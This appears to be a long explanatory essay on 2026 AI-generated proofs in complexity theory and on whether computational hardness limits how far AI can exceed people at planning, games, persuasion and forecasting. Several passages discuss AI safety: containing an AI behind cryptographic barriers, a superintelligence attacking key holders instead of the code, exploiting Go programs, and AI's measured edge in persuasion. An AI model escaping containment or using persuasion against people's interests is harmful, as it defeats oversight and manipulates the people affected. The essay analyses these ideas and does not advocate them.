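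OpenAI's third result concerns the *Fourier transform*, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. Root.cz reports that OpenAI reduced this to about *n* times the square root of log *n*, and proved that no method using only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers can do better. For a million measurements, log *n* (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 4.5 at most. If each step took five times as long as in the old method, the new one would be slower.

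Root.cz also suggests that faster matrix multiplication could change how companies train AI, but a proof that no method can achieve an exponent below 2.25 doesn't make multiplication faster. The October method would help only if it were faster at the matrix sizes companies use. None of the lower exponents found in the decades after Strassen's led to a method that was faster at those sizes.

### What a Lean check covers

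All of these claims rely on Lean. Its kernel, a small part of the program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. The main doubt is therefore whether the statement Lean checked is the one people care about.

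Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London suggests asking about any such proof. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The first question was easy to answer for this proof because Lean's public library already contained the hypothesis as a single line that Alpöge hadn't written.

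ETH is harder to state, because it requires a definition of a computer and of what counts as one step. Suppose a program starts with 2 and squares it 60 times. If each squaring counts as one step, the program takes 60 steps, but the result has more than 10¹⁸ binary digits. A proof that allowed such steps could make an exponential calculation look fast. According to Alkan, neither company had connected its own definition of a computer to a standard one in Lean, and outside researchers did so between 2 and 5 November.

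The Lean versions can also prove less than the papers do. The table shows where each claim stood in early December 2026:

| Claim | Date | What Lean checked | What was still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH is false | 26 October | Both refutations, with a slightly weaker time bound than in OpenAI's paper | The reviewers' verdict, and OpenAI's sharper bound |
| VP differs from VNP | 23 November | That the classes differ, but not necessarily every bound in the papers | Full review by mathematicians |
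| No matrix exponent below 2.25 | 24 November | Methods that use no division | Full review, including methods with division |
| Faster Fourier transform, and a matching limit | 24 November | The main claims | Full review, and tests on real hardware |
| P versus NP | No accepted proof | Nothing | The whole question |

According to Root.cz, the weaker time bound is still enough to refute ETH. The restriction on division comes from *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The restriction probably matters little, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't reduce the number of multiplications needed to multiply matrices of real or complex numbers. Sun's exponent of 2 can therefore be right only if OpenAI's Lean statement means something other than what it seems to mean.

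According to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician has checked its proof of Valiant's conjecture. That is a reason for caution, but human checking can also fail. A Springer journal published *SAT requires exhaustive search*, a paper Aaronson considers nonsense, and the editor-in-chief refused when Williams and other experts asked for a retraction. Unchecked AI manuscripts are no safer, since OpenAI had to withdraw three papers in October because of a sign error. For a claim with a short, familiar statement, a Lean check is now stronger evidence than a journal's acceptance.

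### How secure are the other assumptions?

The main evidence for ETH was that many capable people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. If two AI systems found one on the same day, the human search was less thorough than it seemed. The same argument supports P ≠ NP, so that evidence should now count for less too. But people have looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for much longer, and for tens of thousands of equivalent problems. The new systems also beat every exponential bound for 3-SAT without, as far as anyone has announced, reaching polynomial time. This is some evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but it is weak because the companies haven't said how hard they tried to find one.

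Experts expect any proof that settles whether P equals NP to show that they differ, but they disagree about when it might come. According to Root.cz, Aaronson wrote in November that for the first time he feels such a proof may not be far off. Fortnow expects none in his lifetime. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks the proofs of Valiant's conjecture could bring researchers closer, but that they will probably need new approaches, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

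A proof that P and NP differ would rule out Algorithmica and mean that the worst-case limits could never be overturned. None of the results from October and November has made an NP-hard problem easy. Even if they are all correct, 3-SAT may still take far more than polynomial time, and the two limits on computing permanents and multiplying matrices would be stricter than any proved before.

The assumptions behind cryptographic codes may be less secure than the assumption that NP-hard problems are hard, because codes depend on particular problems being hard for typical inputs. Aaronson wrote in November that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI companies hold unpublished breakthroughs in cryptography, according to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026). He had not seen the details and didn't say which codes might be affected. If the rumour is true, the breakthroughs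 could matter more in practice than the refutation of ETH without showing much about NP-hard problems. Factoring, for example, is probably not NP-hard, so a fast method for it would break RSA without making 3-SAT or planning any easier.

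## Do problems that are hard in theory stay hard in practice?

Engineers routinely solve very large examples of some NP-hard problems, although nearly all experts believe that no fast method solves every NP-hard problem. Nothing that AI systems proved in the autumn of 2026 has changed that belief. Several writers conclude from this that AI can't get far ahead of people, but a theorem about the worst case may have little to do with the cases people need to solve.

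### The argument from hardness

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, rejects the idea that an AI could make itself vastly more intelligent almost overnight. He argues that the work needed to solve most interesting problems grows much faster than the problems' size, so extra intelligence would achieve less than people expect. In chemistry, for example, modelling a molecule exactly means solving the Schrödinger equation, which describes how its electrons behave. Naam says this takes so much computing beyond a few electrons that nobody bothers. Chemists use faster approximations, but these can be wrong, and an AI that relied on them to redesign itself could make mistakes as a result. In a follow-up post, Naam suggested that raising intelligence may also be exponentially hard.

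Naam first published the argument in early 2014, and another novelist, Hertling (2014), soon replied in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*. Hertling compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors that nobody knows precisely.

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, applied the argument to jobs. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his claim that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, and that people who can push that boundary forward will therefore never run out of work.

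Adams makes the most general claim, that hard problems surround people and would surround a superintelligence in the same way. His examples are the travelling-salesman problem, satisfying a list of true-or-false conditions, and packing a bag with a weight limit. He sees this as good news for safety and proposes containing an AI with barriers built from hard problems, like those cryptographers use to protect messages.

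### The missing steps

None of these writers sets out every step between "many problems are hard" and "AI will have modest effects". *Complexity no Bar to AI* fills them in:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent system has to do are NP-hard or harder.
2. Anyone can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. The best solver can therefore handle only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
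5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best solver will therefore make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. AI as a whole will therefore make little difference.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows, but thinks each of the first five steps is questionable or false. Step 7 is doubtful too, because a company can copy a good system as many times as its computers allow, while a world-class human Go player takes 15 years or more to train.

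Step 5 leaves out compounding. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has about 1.6 times as much money after 50 years. A small advantage in each game also adds up over a match. Gwern calculates that the chess program Komodo, as of 2016, would have scored about 94% in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8% of five-game matches.

Step 4 is true of only some tasks. A shipping company often keeps only a few percent of its revenue as profit, so a planning method that cuts costs by 1% or 2% could put it well ahead of its rivals. Shortening a delivery round by 0.01%, however, would make no difference.

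Gwern also argues that the step fails for intelligence itself. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and a person has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to add less, yet people have changed the planet in ways cats haven't. This comparison is suggestive, but the number of neurons can't explain the difference by itself, since elephants have about three times as many as people by Gwern's figures. The comparison does show that diminishing returns to one resource are compatible with enormous differences in results.

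### Ways round the worst case

The first three steps depend on how hard real tasks are, and a proof that a problem is hard applies only under certain conditions. For example, any program that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs at least roughly *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case, or about 28 billion for a billion exam marks. But if every mark is a whole number from 0 to 100, a program can count how often each mark occurs and then write them out in order. That minimum doesn't apply to this program because it never compares two marks. Gwern calls this giving up generality, since the method works only for lists with a limited range of values.

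Planning is a more impressive example because its standard form is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. A planner that limits the number of time steps can translate the question of whether a plan exists into a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. It then runs a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for values that meet all the conditions. Trying every combination of values becomes hopeless at around 100 variables, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planner solved a problem about satellites with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. The search took 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

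The solver managed this because the conditions in such problems constrain each other tightly. Once it assumes that a satellite is pointing at one star at a given moment, it can rule out every other direction for that moment, which settles many other variables. On the satellite problem, the solver never had to undo a choice. When a modern solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

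Randomness can also help. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number is prime by doing a quick calculation with a randomly chosen number. A prime always passes, but a number that isn't prime passes at most a quarter of the time. Such a number has less than a one in 10³⁰ chance of passing 50 independent rounds, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from a hardware fault. But most theorists believe that randomness never turns an exponential problem into a polynomial one. In 2002 researchers found a polynomial-time test for primes that needs no randomness.

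People can sometimes replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot doesn't have to navigate as well as a person does if the owner puts barcodes on the floor. It only has to read the codes, so it doesn't need general vision.

An approximate answer is often good enough too. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* is a travelling-salesman problem with 1,904,711 towns and research bases around the world. The best known tour, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is about 7.5 million kilometres long, and researchers have proved that no tour can be more than about 3,500 kilometres shorter. It is therefore at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest tour, slightly better than the 0.0474% that Gwern gives. Further searching now yields very little, and the record fell by only 7.6 kilometres between October 2011 and June 2020.

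All three of Adams's examples are therefore much less of an obstacle than he suggests. Computers find round trips that are nearly the shortest possible, solve lists of conditions with millions of variables, and can always pack a bag to within 1% of the best value. The general problems are still NP-hard, but people who need routes and plans rarely meet the cases that make them hard.

### Finding the best answer and proving it

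Researchers have also found the shortest possible tours through tens of thousands of places. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes the largest solved case, a chip-design problem from Bell Laboratories. The proof was too large to check by hand, so Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2008) certified the result.

To prove that a tour is the shortest, a computer needs a lower bound, a length that no tour can beat. It gets one by dropping some of the problem's rules and solving the easier version. Suppose six towns form two groups of three, with roads of 1 km within each group and 10 km between the groups. If the only rule is that every town must have two roads in use, the shortest choice is two separate triangles totaling 6 km. But any tour has to cross between the groups at least twice. Adding that rule raises the lower bound to 24 km, and a tour of 24 km exists, so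 that tour must be the shortest. For large problems, the program Concorde finds many such rules by itself, and it splits the problem into cases when new rules stop helping.

For the Swedish tour, proving that a route was the shortest took far more computing than finding one almost as short. According to the University of Waterloo's *SW24978*, researchers had a tour of 855,683 units in August 2001, after just over five days of computing on one processor. It was only 86 units, or 0.01%, longer than the shortest possible tour. They couldn't know that yet, because even two days later their lower bound left room for a tour 352 units shorter. Proving that Helsgaun's 2003 tour was the shortest took about 85 years of processing time, mostly on 96 Georgia Tech machines when they were otherwise idle, according to the University of Waterloo.

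The same difference appears at other sizes. The University of Waterloo's *DBJ2924* reports that, for a chip problem with 2,924 points, finding the best tour took about an hour and proving it was the best took a week. The university's *Slice of Jeju* reports that in December 2024 Helsgaun found a very good tour of 81,998 South Korean bars in about a day. Within days, three independent runs of his program had produced tours of the same length, which suggested that this length was close to the shortest possible but didn't prove it.

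Finding a good tour is easier than proving that no shorter one exists, partly because one example is enough and anyone can check its length by adding up the distances. The proof has to rule out every alternative, and nobody knows a form of proof that is always short. Eurasia Review therefore recommends that routing software report how much shorter the best route could still be. A hospital sending out medicines can then decide whether to wait for a better route.

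These records also count against step 3. A computer that tries every tour can handle only around 20 places, while Concorde has solved a case with 85,900. On the same NP-hard problem, the best solver can therefore handle cases thousands of times as large as a poor one can. But it's hard to predict from size which cases Concorde can solve. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists no proven best tour for 33,708 places in Burma, far fewer than 85,900. The best known tour there is within 0.031% of the lower bound on tour length.

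### Protein shapes

Protein folding, another of Naam's examples, has proved easier in practice than the theory might suggest. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* lists "optimally folding proteins" among the NP-complete problems. The proofs, from the late 1990s, concern simplified models. In one, the protein is a string of two kinds of bead on a grid, one of which avoids water, and the task is to fold the string so that as many water-avoiding beads as possible touch each other.

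If each of 100 links in a protein chain could point in three directions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't be passing through every shape. Aaronson (2005) surveys proposals for solving NP-complete problems with folding proteins, soap bubbles and other physical systems. He suggests that physicists could treat the difficulty of these problems as a constraint on their theories. If he is right, the proteins in our cells can't be worst-case instances of the folding problem. Evolution would explain this, because organisms that depended on slow or unreliable folding would tend to die out.

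In November 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured, and it compares each new protein with related ones in other species instead of searching for the shape with the lowest energy. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. Naam was right that trillions of times more computing power per dollar hadn't solved the problem. A new method solved much of it, but only because biologists had spent decades collecting the data by experiment.

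AlphaFold doesn't refute the NP-hardness proofs, and it doesn't do everything biologists want. Its predictions are less reliable for arbitrary chains with no relatives in nature, because it has little information to use. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it. AlphaFold 2 also tends to give one shape for proteins that switch between several, and it wasn't built to predict how a single mutation changes a protein's stability. The exact quantum calculations Naam described still take as much computation as before, but AlphaFold doesn't need them.

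### A limit that people share

Any problems that remain hard would be hard for people too. In the passage on imperfect methods that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, Aaronson writes that P ≠ NP would limit all digital computers and plausibly human brains. P ≠ NP therefore doesn't imply any difference between people and machines. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot takeover but wouldn't guarantee one.

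Agents that face the same computational limit can still differ widely in ability, although sceptics could argue that they all get stuck at about the same point. Deciding who wins at Go on an *n*-by-*n* board is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, yet programs beat every human player on the standard board. Gwern points out that Myhrvold himself names chess and Go as games that machines play at superhuman levels, although they are hard in the same sense that he thinks will protect mathematicians. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 also make his prediction about mathematics look doubtful.

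Gwern goes too far in concluding that complexity classes offer "little guidance" about what people or AI systems can do. A complexity theorist who debated the essay with him online accepted his points about speed, typical inputs and unproven conjectures, but replied that many problems are hard in practice for reasons the theory explains. The theorist gave the example of a randomly chosen Go position. Even a computer the size of the galaxy might be unable to work out who would win with perfect play, and by how much. A superintelligence could still beat every person from that position, but it would be far from all-powerful.

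Complexity also remains a useful guide to which methods to try. The fact that a list can be sorted in about *n* log *n* steps is good evidence that sorting is easy in practice, though such rules have exceptions. Finding exact probabilities in large networks of connected facts is NP-hard, so a developer who planned to build an AGI around that calculation should expect the plan to fail, however many computers were available. The travelling-salesman records took decades of work on methods made for that one problem, so they are consistent with this advice.

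### Where hardness still bites

Cryptography is the clearest case of problems that stay hard in practice. Cryptographers choose problems whose typical examples are hard, and then invite other experts to attack them. Most problems that are hard in theory come from nature or business, and the examples people meet are often easy.

Breaking RSA encryption by factoring a large number can be written as a SAT problem. The formula describes a circuit that multiplies two unknown numbers and requires their product to equal the number to be factored. For a 2,048-bit number, the formula has a few million variables, fewer than the satellite problem that Rintanen's planner solved in 14.5 seconds, but no published solver comes close to finding the factors.

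Even cryptographers can't rely on NP-hardness alone. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a code based on Subset Sum, a close relative of Adams's bag-packing problem. They started from a list in which every number is larger than all the earlier ones together, such as 2, 3, 7, 14 and 30. It is easy to find which numbers in such a list add up to a given total. For 24, you work down from the largest number and take each one that still fits, which gives 14, 7 and 3. Merkle and Hellman then disguised the list with some arithmetic so that it looked random. Adi Shamir broke the basic version in 1982 by finding a way through the disguise. Subset Sum is NP-hard in general, but the particular lists used in the code were not hard to solve.

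*Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the difficulty of the mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security. The US National Security Agency has read protected messages by tampering with computers in the mail, tapping private cables and exploiting faulty software. *10 quick takes about AGI* expects that even a superintelligence could not break some codes, but questions whether that would matter if it could attack the people who hold the keys instead.

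These are good reasons to reject Adams's proposal to rely on codes to contain an AI. But a strong code does restrict what an attacker can do. If two simple devices can only encrypt text and send it to each other, a spy has to break the code or gain access to one of the devices, which the owners can guard. Adams is too confident about the codes themselves, though. He writes that serious people are mostly not worried about AI breaking cryptography, but by December 2026 government agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid move to stronger codes.

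Random problems can also be hard without anyone designing them to be. Suppose a computer generates a 3-SAT problem with 1,000 variables and randomly chosen conditions. Some setting of the variables almost always meets all the conditions if there are 4,000 of them, but almost never if there are 4,500. The change comes at about 4.27 conditions per variable, and problems near that point tend to take solvers longest. When no setting works, proving it with the reasoning that standard solvers use almost always takes exponentially many steps, as Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988. A random problem with a few hundred variables can therefore be harder for a solver than a planning problem with millions.

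An opponent can make an easy problem hard by choosing the input. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, picks one item, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and then does the same with each part. It usually sorts 100,000 items with about two million comparisons. But if it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, each round removes only one item, and the total rises to about five billion. An attacker can overload a server that sorts this way by sending it ordered lists. Picking the item at random prevents this, because the attacker can no longer tell which lists will be slow. Not every system has such a simple defence. The amateur who beat the best Go programs won by steering them into positions that they handled badly.

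### When is a hardness result informative?

A hardness result is most informative about a real task when the inputs are hard, only an exact answer is acceptable, and nobody can replace the task with an easier one. Breaking a good code by mathematics alone meets all three conditions. Planning a delivery round meets none of them, because the map isn't a worst case, a slightly longer route is fine, and the company can change its delivery times.

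Many tasks fall in between. A chip maker who wants to know that a circuit never gives a wrong answer needs a proof. SAT solvers can often provide one because engineers build circuits from regular parts, but circuits that multiply large numbers are notoriously hard to check. The NP-hardness of SAT is a reason to expect solvers to fail on some circuits, but it doesn't show which ones. The chip maker can predict that better from experience with similar circuits.

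Most of the research and engineering that a superintelligence would have to do better than people is even harder to classify. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that someone who didn't know might guess that designing a modern processor would take an impossible amount of trial and error. People do design them, but this is only weak evidence about other tasks, because engineers mostly attempt things they have some hope of finishing. Groups of experts succeed without solving worst cases, and a machine could outdo them with better shortcuts. How much better they could be depends on the task, and complexity theory rarely provides a figure.

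## How far above human performance is there room to go?

Complexity theory rarely provides a figure for a task's *headroom*, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. A superintelligence can only match people at a task they already do perfectly, though perhaps more quickly or cheaply. When the best people are far from the limit, a machine can beat them by a wide margin while still being far from perfect.

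For most tasks nobody knows the best possible performance, so nobody can measure exactly how much room there is above human performance. If a machine beats the best people by some margin, there is at least that much room. Failure to beat them is much weaker evidence about the limit, because a better machine may succeed later.

### Games with and without room at the top

Noughts and crosses leaves no room to improve on the best human play. A player who makes no mistakes never loses, and many children learn to play that way. A computer can search all 255,168 possible games in moments, but it can't beat such a child.

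A game can be very complicated and still leave little room above the best human player. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, far too many for anyone to memorise, yet its best player, Marion Tinsley, probably played almost perfectly. He lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a perfect player could not have forced a win against Tinsley unless he made one.

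In Go, there was a lot of room above the best human play. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a stronger version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without studying human games, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, so long practice by many talented people doesn't show that they are near a ceiling.

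Chess ratings allow a more precise comparison. If one player's Elo rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen was rated about 2,840, and Stockfish, the strongest program, was rated roughly 3,640 on engine lists. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 1 / 1.01, or 99%, which could mean 98 wins and two draws in 100 games. This figure is rough because engines are rated on games against each other, so their scale may not match the human one.

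A small advantage on each move can produce such a score. Suppose a champion makes a losing mistake on one move in 50 and an engine on one in 1,000, a difference of less than two percentage points. Over a game of 40 moves, the champion has a 55% chance of making at least one losing mistake and the engine has a 4% chance. Over a six-game match, the champion has less than a 1% chance of avoiding such mistakes, while the engine has a 79% chance.

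### What a doubling of computing power buys in games

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle play against itself at different search depths. Searching one move deeper added around 200 rating points at first, and less at greater depths. With alpha-beta pruning, an extra move takes about six times as much computation at best, or a little over two and a half doublings, so each doubling initially added nearly 80 points.

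At that rate, a millionfold increase in computing power, which is 20 doublings, would add about 1,550 points, roughly the difference between a casual player and the world champion. A fixed gain per doubling means that each extra unit of computing adds less, but chess programs still passed every human player because computing power grew exponentially.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones tested how long such gains last. He used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards small enough to compare his programs with perfect play. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points, or 150 per doubling, until the programs approached perfect play. A 150-point lead gives an expected score of about 70%. Once the programs were close to perfect play, more computation added almost nothing.

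Chess engines may now be approaching a ceiling. The best ones draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of engine tournaments use unbalanced openings to get decisive results. More computing power can't turn a draw into a win if the opponent makes no mistakes. These draws give some indication of where the ceiling is on an ordinary board, which can't be inferred from the proof that chess is computationally hard on ever larger boards.

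### The case for low ceilings elsewhere

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chess is unusual. Machines dominate it, they say, because people calculate slowly, and speed doesn't matter for most real work. They expect AI to far outperform people on relatively few real-world tasks. On many others, they think chance affects the outcome so much that people are already close to the lowest achievable error.

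For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In an interview with EFF, a digital-rights group, Narayanan adds that doctors are limited by what medical research has discovered, and that no piece of writing could make readers believe something they never wanted to believe.

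In forecasting, *irreducible error* is the error that no forecaster can avoid. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For events with a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 70% averages 0.21, and one who always says 60% averages 0.22. If chance alone decides whether each event happens, nobody can average less than 0.21, so the forecaster who says 60% is already within 0.01 of the limit.

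But the 70% may only reflect what the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose a better-informed forecaster can tell that two thirds of these events have a 95% chance and the rest have a 20% chance. The overall chance is still 70%, but this forecaster's average score is 0.085. The argument for a low ceiling therefore depends on how much useful information people are missing or failing to use.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that predicting protein shapes doesn't depend on thinking quickly. It says accuracy had stalled at around 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%. The apparent ceiling was a limit of the methods people were using. This is a good reason not to infer a ceiling from a lack of progress, but the result may not carry over to predicting elections, which don't repeat the way the folding of one kind of protein does.

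The reply also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI can't usefully be called more intelligent than people who work with AI. If the comparison is always with a person who has the same AI, every improvement in the machine counts as an improvement in the person, even if the person adds nothing. In chess, teams of a player and an engine once beat engines playing alone, but the reply dates the end of the human contribution to around 2013.

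### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders ranging from randomly recruited people to champion debaters. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, these people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

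The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some prepared extensively. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

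| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

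The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that machines win mostly through speed, but speed mattered in a task where they expected it to make no difference.

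Hackenburg and colleagues think speed helps because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted the size of the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters matched the slowed AI even though their figures imply fewer than five claims per conversation. There must also be a limit to how much extra claims can help, because people can read only so much in 14 minutes.

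In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by nearly 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

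These results contradict the idea that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in written conversations with strangers about policy. They don't test whether AI can make people act against their own interests. Giving up part of £1 costs very little, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier experiment in which people gave up £20, because people often donate to charity willingly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides linked to chatbots, but these don't show whether the AI was more persuasive than a person would have been. Persuasion may also work differently face to face, or between people who trust each other.

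### Forecasting

AI forecasters have recently caught up with the best human forecasters but have not clearly passed them. The platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two differences are too small to show that the professionals were better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

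In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the platform's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

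Another comparison uses *superforecasters*, people who have been exceptionally good at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because people and bots predict the same events in the same season.

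Some researchers test AI on events whose outcomes are already known, which is quicker but less reliable. Claims of parity based on such tests are doubtful, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, because information about the outcome can leak into what the system reads.

If people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should now level off near human performance. Daniel Reeves expects this, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, did only 3% to 6% better than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and film earnings. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that sports leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, so even a large improvement in forecasting looks small. For sports, the market's advantage over the better model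 was half as large as the gain from knowing the teams' records. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives some support to Reeves. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, including some humans, and on some questions they could see a market price. Dominus found none that reliably beat the price. This could mean little useful information was left to find, but the price already combines many people's knowledge, so beating it is harder than beating one expert.

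There are also signs of room for improvement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that AI systems can do a week of human research in half an hour, but fail to open some web pages and sometimes misapply the rules of probability. Developers can probably fix much of this. People also differ widely in skill. The article in Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

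So far the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, since AI has matched trained people without clearly outperforming them. But the bots closed nearly all of a 20-point gap in about a year and are still improving, so their current performance is a poor guide to the limit. Other kinds of forecast may leave more room to outperform people, or may just be harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI worse than superforecasters at *conditional* questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

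### Chaos and the weather

In a *chaotic* system, small errors in the initial measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double at a fixed rate, a forecast stays useful for the doubling time multiplied by log₂(*E*/*e*), where *e* is the initial error and *E* is the largest error the user can accept. Halving the initial error therefore extends the useful forecast by only one doubling time.

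Suppose errors in temperature double every two days, and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 6.4 degrees. An initial error of 0.1 degrees reaches that size after six doublings, or 12 days. Halving the initial error extends the forecast to 14 days. A 30-day forecast needs measurements 512 times as precise as the original, with an error of about 0.0002 degrees.

Real weather may be even less predictable. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter and so on, no number of halvings would add more than two days. Estimates based on this idea put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

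Weather forecasts have improved slowly but steadily. According to the Financial Times' *Is the world becoming more predictable?*, the best seven-day forecasts made with AI are now as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980, a gain of four days in about 45 years. If hardware improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give, the computing power a dollar buys grew roughly a hundred millionfold over the same period.

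AI has greatly reduced the computing needed for good weather forecasts and made them somewhat more accurate. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on decades of past weather and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. It beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. A later model, GenCast, gives probabilities for up to 15 days ahead and beat the leading probabilistic system on 97% of measures. These gains are clear, but they are mostly in forecasts within the two-week limit.

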